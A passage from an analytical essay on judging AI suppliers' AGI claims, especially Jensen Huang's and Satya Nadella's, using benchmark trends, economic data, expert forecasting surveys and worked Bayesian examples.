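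Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which Kahn describes, avoids the problem by not adding up points. It lists ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition, and compares an AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, a system would have to match the median adult in all ten. This is a lower standard in each faculty than the well-educated adult used by Hendrycks and his colleagues. The DeepMind researchers found existing tests weakest for five of the faculties and offered $200,000 in prizes for better ones, so nobody could yet use the framework to certify AGI.

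Kahn reports that in March 2026 AI models still did much worse than average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. Astra's performance in the ARC games is strong evidence of progress in learning from experience. OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. Reynolds regards this as a way to "fake persistence". A person who relied on notes like this would have a serious memory problem, but might still do most jobs well.

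None of these measures supports the unqualified claim that "AGI has arrived". Huang's more cautious remark to investors in August, that AI had achieved AGI "for many tasks", is true if it means only that AI matches people at many tasks, which is a much smaller claim.

### Nadella's growth test

Nadella's benchmark was 10% growth for the world economy, though he also mentioned 5% after inflation for developed countries. The US economy grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported. That rate is close to Nadella's lower figure but less than half of the 10%, and it covers only one quarter in one country.

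The government revised that figure upwards partly because of business investment in the AI build-out, which is weak evidence of what AI can do. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre never earns anything, though imported chips don't count towards the total. Cloud companies such as Microsoft can therefore move the economy a little closer to Nadella's benchmark just by spending.

Output per hour is a better guide to whether AI is making people more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already transforming work across the economy, productivity growth should be speeding up. Nadella's test clearly hasn't been met, but he gave no deadline, so it can't yet be counted as failed.

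### Forecasters who sell no computing

The other suppliers' dated forecasts are not due yet, but readers can still compare them with the views of people who have no chips or data centres to sell.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Nadella, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year Patel had put superintelligence most of a decade away, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, judging full automation as likely to come before 2040 as after. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.

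The best-known survey of experts dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for their forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found in 2022.

| Forecaster and year of forecast | What AI would do | Date |
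|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2024 | Do well on every test | By March 2029 |
| Patel, 2026 | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Sundar Pichai of Google, 2025 | Reach AGI, loosely defined | Slightly after 2030 |
| Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, 2023 | Be ten times as intelligent as all people combined | 2033 |
| Erdil, 2026 | Automate all work | 2040 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperform people at every task | 2047 (50% chance) |
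| AI researchers, 2023 | Be able to automate every occupation | 2116 (50% chance) |

The suppliers' dates are earlier than most of the others, as we would expect if their interests affected their forecasts. But Patel's date is as early as Pichai's for a more demanding result, so a person can reach a short timeline without selling computing. Huang's date is the earliest in the table mainly because he set the easiest standard.

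The last two rows show how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task could also take over every occupation. Yet the researchers put the second result 69 years later. Since two versions of nearly the same question produced a gap that large, the seven-year difference between Son and Erdil may not reflect a real disagreement.

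Many of the surveyed researchers would surely answer differently now. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. METR reported on 20 November 2026 that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, most of them in software, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass a working month of about 167 hours in September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

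That trend fits Patel's forecast better than it fits the old survey, but Erdil's forecast could still be right. The 27-hour result is for tasks with checkable answers, and much valuable work has none. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an employee. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in each hour of work, one that completed 27-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Companies could still profit from such a model by checking its work, but they couldn't leave it to run a department.

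### Right without special knowledge

Even if everyone agrees in March 2029 that Huang's exam forecast came true, it will be poor evidence that running Nvidia let him see something others couldn't. Claude 3 Opus, which was available to the public, scored above the pass mark on his own example of a difficult exam within weeks of his talk. Anyone who followed published test results could have made the same forecast. "Within five years" would also have been correct if AI had taken four years longer.

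Humanity's Last Exam made a riskier forecast. When the best score on its test was 8.3%, the paper said models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The record was 48.4% in February 2026, so the forecast was slightly too optimistic, but it named both a score and a date and came close to each. It is better evidence of forecasting skill than Huang's success, and it was made without access to chip orders.

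A speaker with something to sell may also predict rapid progress whatever the evidence, and will be right whenever progress is rapid. If house prices rise in eight years out of ten, an estate agent who predicts a rise every January will be right 80% of the time. The problem is worse when people quote only the best records. If 32 executives each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all five right, and people will quote that executive's record.

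Huang told the Stanford audience to allow five years for a model to beat the average gastroenterology test-taker. OpenAI's o1-preview did so six months later, in September 2024. Huang would have a better claim to special knowledge if he had predicted this result by that autumn while outside experts doubted it.

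## Deciding how much weight a supplier's forecast deserves

Within hours of Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" post in September 2026, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also quotes Marcus as calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hunter Horsley, who runs a cryptocurrency company, thought Huang was the "most credible referee". Readers can treat a statement like Huang's as evidence without fully trusting it, and it should usually change their minds a little.

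### The argument that Huang was selling chips

Huang wrote the post in reply to Chase Lochmiller, whose company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. OpenAI was more cautious about its own model. Its president said he thought the company had reached AGI but left readers to decide, and its official account did not use the term.

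TechSpot thought Huang sounded like he was trying to sell chips, both in September and when he first declared AGI in March. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* argued similarly that if people believe AGI has arrived, investors have a reason to pay for the next 400,000 GPUs and towns have a reason to accept the data centres that house them. TechRadar's explanation fits the chip shortage better, because Nvidia could already sell every chip it made but still needed others to finance and build sites for later ones.

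If Huang's main aim was to raise demand, though, he had passed up a better opportunity 11 days earlier. When an analyst on an earnings call asked him what AGI would do to demand, Huang called such milestones "kind of senseless". Statements on an earnings call may carry more legal risk than a post on X, which could explain his caution.

Share prices don't settle the question, because the Astra model had come out only three days before Huang's post and nobody can separate their effects. On the first trading day after the post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead.

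After listing Nvidia's interests, The Next Web rightly added, "None of that makes the claim false." If Huang would have declared AGI whether or not it was true, as his critics say, his post is not evidence either way. A reader who had thought the claim 30% likely should still think it 30% likely, and Huang's motive is no reason to drop to 20%.

A claim should lower a reader's estimate only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. A company whose orders are falling might promise a breakthrough because it has no good results to report. This could apply to a neocloud with heavy debts, but not to Nvidia, whose sales had just doubled.

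The critics have interests too. Marcus has a public bet about what AI must do to count as AGI, and would be embarrassed if Huang were right. But readers need to discount a claim for its source's interests only if they have to take the claim on trust. Anyone can read Huang's post and confirm that it contains no definition of AGI.

Forrester, which sells research and advice rather than chips, also concluded that AGI had arrived. It also has a commercial interest, since its post ends by inviting clients to book a guidance session. But it gave readers a definition they could apply and reject, using criteria it had published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. At the lowest of Forrester's four stages, AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is far less than matching people across a broad range of tasks.

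### What a supplier can see

The best reason to listen to suppliers is that they have data other people lack. Huang told analysts in August that Nvidia had "a lot greater visibility now upstream and downstream", because it works with memory makers at one end of the supply chain and power and property companies at the other. Its chips also run models from nearly every leading developer. In announcing Nvidia's results that day, Huang said a single lab had been driving the build-out a year earlier, and several were now growing in parallel. An individual lab would have difficulty seeing this growth among its competitors.

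Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows where such data might help. It analyses a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
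| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did fairly well on most of the tests without access to anyone's order book, but their revenue forecast was barely half the true figure, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, which explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

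A supplier that knew how much computing the labs had ordered for 2025 might have made a better revenue forecast. Nvidia's sales forecasts, such as its August growth forecast that far exceeded analysts' expectations, also deserve serious attention because Nvidia sees orders that analysts don't.

Orders are much weaker evidence of when AI will gain a particular ability. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI requires a training run ten times larger than any so far. Nvidia may know when a lab could have enough chips for that run, and this should affect the forecaster's date. But Nvidia's delivery schedule can't show whether a run of that size would produce AGI, which is the most uncertain part of the forecast.

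### How far to move an estimate

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, meaning that within five years AI will be able to do any job a person does at a computer. A supplier then says that AGI is near in this sense. The reader thinks there is a 90% chance the supplier would say this if it were true and a 75% chance if it were false, since the supplier benefits when people believe it either way.

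In 1,000 such situations, AGI would be near in 300, and the supplier would say so in 270 of them. In the other 700, AGI would not be near, but the supplier would still say it was in 525. The reader would therefore hear the claim 795 times, and it would be true in 270 of them, or 34%. Hearing the claim raises the reader's estimate only from 30% to 34%.

Silence would be more informative, lowering the estimate to about 15%, because the supplier would say nothing in 30 of the 300 cases where AGI was near and in 175 of the 700 where it was not. This inference holds only if the reader had good reason to expect a statement. Colette Kress, for instance, is Nvidia's finance chief, so her silence on AGI shows little about her views.

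Repeated claims are also easy to overcount. Suppliers share the same incentive, read the same test results, and hear each other's speeches. If five suppliers made the claim but four would simply repeat whatever the first one said, the estimate should stay at 34%. It would rise to about 52% if each supplier's decision to speak were independent of the others once we knew whether AGI was near.

A claim against interest can move the estimate much further. Suppose a supplier that would gain from belief in AGI denies that AGI is near. The reader thinks the supplier would do this with probability 0.1 if AGI were near and 0.4 if it were not. The supplier would then deny it in 30 of the 300 cases where AGI was near and 280 of the 700 where it wasn't. Only 30 of the 310 denials would be wrong, so the estimate falls from 30% to about 10%.

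### Why Nadella's scepticism is a weaker case

Satya Nadella dismissed AGI announcements as benchmark hacking, even though Microsoft earns money from the AI boom. But he did not say that AGI was far away, so his remark is not a real example of a supplier denying that AGI is near.

Microsoft also had reasons to play AGI down, including a contract under which it could have lost rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI was found to have been reached. Suppose those reasons gave Nadella a 35% chance of sounding sceptical if AGI was near and a 40% chance if it wasn't. His scepticism would then lower the estimated probability that AGI was near only from 30% to 27%.

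| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Estimate after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier says AGI is near | 0.9 | 0.75 | 34% |
| A supplier denies it, against its interest | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| A supplier with its own reasons for doubt denies it | 0.35 | 0.4 | 27% |

Nadella may have been sincere, and the last row allows for that. But if he would have said much the same thing in either case, his sincerity doesn't make the statement more informative about AGI. Before treating a remark as a claim against interest, a reader should check whether it serves another of the speaker's interests.

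### How interested forecasters have done

Nobody seems to have scored chip and cloud suppliers' AGI forecasts as a group, and few of those forecasts have reached their dates. The closest evidence on how incentives affect forecasts comes from forecasts of company earnings. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) compares managers' forecasts with the earnings their companies later reported. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study covered 600 companies between 1996 and 2000.

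Rogers and Stocken found that managers biased their forecasts in ways that suited their incentives, especially when investors would find it hard to detect the bias. Under those conditions, financially distressed companies were more optimistic than healthy ones. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms were more pessimistic than others, possibly to discourage new competitors. Investors immediately discounted forecasts that were better than analysts expected, but at first they took bad news at face value, even though it was also predictably biased.

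If managers slant forecasts that an audited report will soon test, they can slant claims about AGI even more freely, because no report will ever test those. The study also gives a reason to suspect that a dominant company such as Nvidia might forecast its sales too cautiously. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 did beat the top of its forecast range, though companies have other reasons to set targets they can beat.

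*The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) divides what managers said alongside their forecasts into "soft talk" and statements about the future that investors could later verify. Bad-news forecasts always moved share prices, but good-news forecasts did so only when managers added verifiable statements. A price change shows that investors believed a forecast, not that it was accurate, and Rogers and Stocken's results suggest that investors trusted bad news too readily.

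Surveys of AI experts help show whether working in the industry makes people optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). But the forecasts of industry professionals on the panel did not differ systematically from those of the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists.

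*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy specialists, 69 economists, 38 people with excellent forecasting records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. Opinions differed more within these groups than between them. Every group thought the least likely outcome was that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14.0% chance on average, and superforecasters 12.6%.

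So working in the industry doesn't seem to explain the leaders' optimism. Leaders may be more optimistic because they have more to gain, because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to found AI companies. The surveys can't separate these explanations. Karger and colleagues' industry sample is also small, and people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey may be unusual. The researchers finished collecting answers in February 2026, before much of that year's progress.

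Optimistic forecasts about AI have sometimes been right. In a 2022 tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate and other subjects, and 38 of the questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while domain experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

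On climate technology, the domain experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, while the superforecasters' was 32 times. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were more optimistic in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast. They didn't necessarily have anything to sell, so the tournament is better evidence about the effect of closeness to a field than about the effect of financial interest.

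Individual records are harder to interpret. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades an investor's annual forecasts about AI. Of 69 forecasts, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, for a score of 57% if the partly right ones get half credit. That is a respectable public record, but the report grades its own forecasts, and the score means little unless readers know how hard the questions were.

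The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as well as he could. The definition, date and bet made his claim worth checking and were signs that he probably believed it, but *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast false.

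### Signs of an informative claim

A forecast deserves more weight when it has a testable definition, a date and a stated level of confidence, when it rests on data the public didn't already have, and when the speaker would lose something by being wrong. It deserves less when its definition keeps changing, when the speaker promotes a product in the same sentence, or when no result could prove it wrong. Three statements by Huang and Nvidia show how much one company's forecasts can vary on these criteria.

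| Sign | Huang at Stanford, March 2024 | Huang on X, September 2026 | Nvidia's growth forecast, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable definition | Partly: AI does well on every test, with no pass mark | None | Yes: revenue in its accounts |
| Date | March 2029 | Already true | January 2028 |
| Stated confidence | "I'm guessing" | None given | "Approximately 70%" growth, with no probability |
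| Cost if wrong | Some embarrassment | Very little | Unsold parts, a lower share price and possible lawsuits |
| New data | None | Number of chips used, but nothing new about ability | Customers' forecasts and the supply Nvidia has secured |
| Product promoted | No | Yes | Nvidia's sales are the subject |

The growth forecast does best, but it is about demand, so a reader who gives it a lot of weight should become more confident about Nvidia's sales and hardly change their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Its mention of products doesn't count against it, because nobody could forecast Nvidia's sales without discussing what it sells.

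The Stanford forecast is the most useful of the three on AI's abilities, though public exam results supported it and it required no special access. The September post is the least useful, and even its chip figure was unclear. Roytburg reports that Huang deleted an earlier version that said 300,000, and The Next Web notes that the final wording could mean either 100,000 GPUs or 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each. Huang almost certainly meant GPUs, since that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, far more than anyone is known to have used for training.

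### What to do with such a claim

An investor should separate a supplier's sales forecast from its AGI forecast and give most weight to the sales forecast. Nvidia's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on the day it forecast 70% growth, according to Fortune (2026), though it had also just reported better results than analysts expected. Even an investor who is sure AGI is coming can't assume a supplier's shares will rise. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that faster growth should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. At a real rate of 2%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $82 today. At 10% it is worth $39, so future profits would have to more than double to keep the shares at the same value.

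Halperin considers real rates a better signal of expected AGI than share prices. Real rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because of data-centre spending, in his view, but they are still far below 10%. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that investors were disappointed. They may sometimes have been frightened instead, since investors also buy government bonds for safety, which lowers yields.

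A policymaker should rarely change a plan because of a supplier's AGI claim. Nearly any precaution worth taking at 34% is also worth taking at 30%, so learning that the speaker sells chips is no reason to abandon it. Policymakers can learn more from suppliers by asking about what they know best, such as how much computing each lab will receive and when. For evidence about dangerous abilities, they should look to independent tests and to people who work with unreleased models. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His essay deserves more weight than Huang's post because he knows the models directly and a slowdown could cost his employer money, though it would cost less if every lab slowed down.

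A buyer of computing should ask whether the purchase would pay for itself with the AI that already exists. Suppose a company can rent capacity for $10 million and expects it to return $8 million from ordinary use, or $14 million if AGI arrives during the contract. At a 30% chance of AGI, the expected return is $9.8 million and the company should decline. If the supplier's claim raises the company's estimate to 34%, the expected return becomes $10.04 million, a gain of $40,000. A sensible buyer would not sign for so little, and could instead ask for a shorter contract or a right to cancel. A supplier that expects demand to soar should lose little by offering either, because it could rent the capacity to someone else.
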